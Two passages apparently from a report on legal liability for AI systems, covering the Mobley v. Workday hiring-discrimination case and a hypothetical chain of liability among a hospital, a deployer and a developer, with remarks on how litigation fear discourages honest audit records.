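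Under American employment law, employers remain liable for discrimination even when a vendor's software made or influenced the decision, according to National Law Review's *AI Employment Law*. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had applied for more than 150 jobs through Workday's hiring platform sued the vendor. In July 2024, a court let his claims proceed on the theory that employers had delegated screening to Workday and so made it their agent. In May 2025, it conditionally allowed other older applicants to join the case. The rulings suggest that a vendor and its customers may both be liable for the same decision, though neither establishes that the software discriminated.

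The injured patient might likewise sue the hospital, which took no part in the decisions in the table. The hospital could then try to recover its costs from Deployer B, and Deployer B from Developer A. In the first version of the accident, Deployer B would have a strong case against Developer A, unless it had signed a contract limiting Developer A's liability to a month's fees.

Fear of lawsuits can also discourage companies from keeping honest records. A manager who writes "we know about this risk and accept it" creates evidence for the patient's lawyers, and New York's employers had a similar reason not to publish bad results. Regulators can counter this by letting companies submit full audit records confidentially and penalising a missing record more heavily than an unfavourable one.
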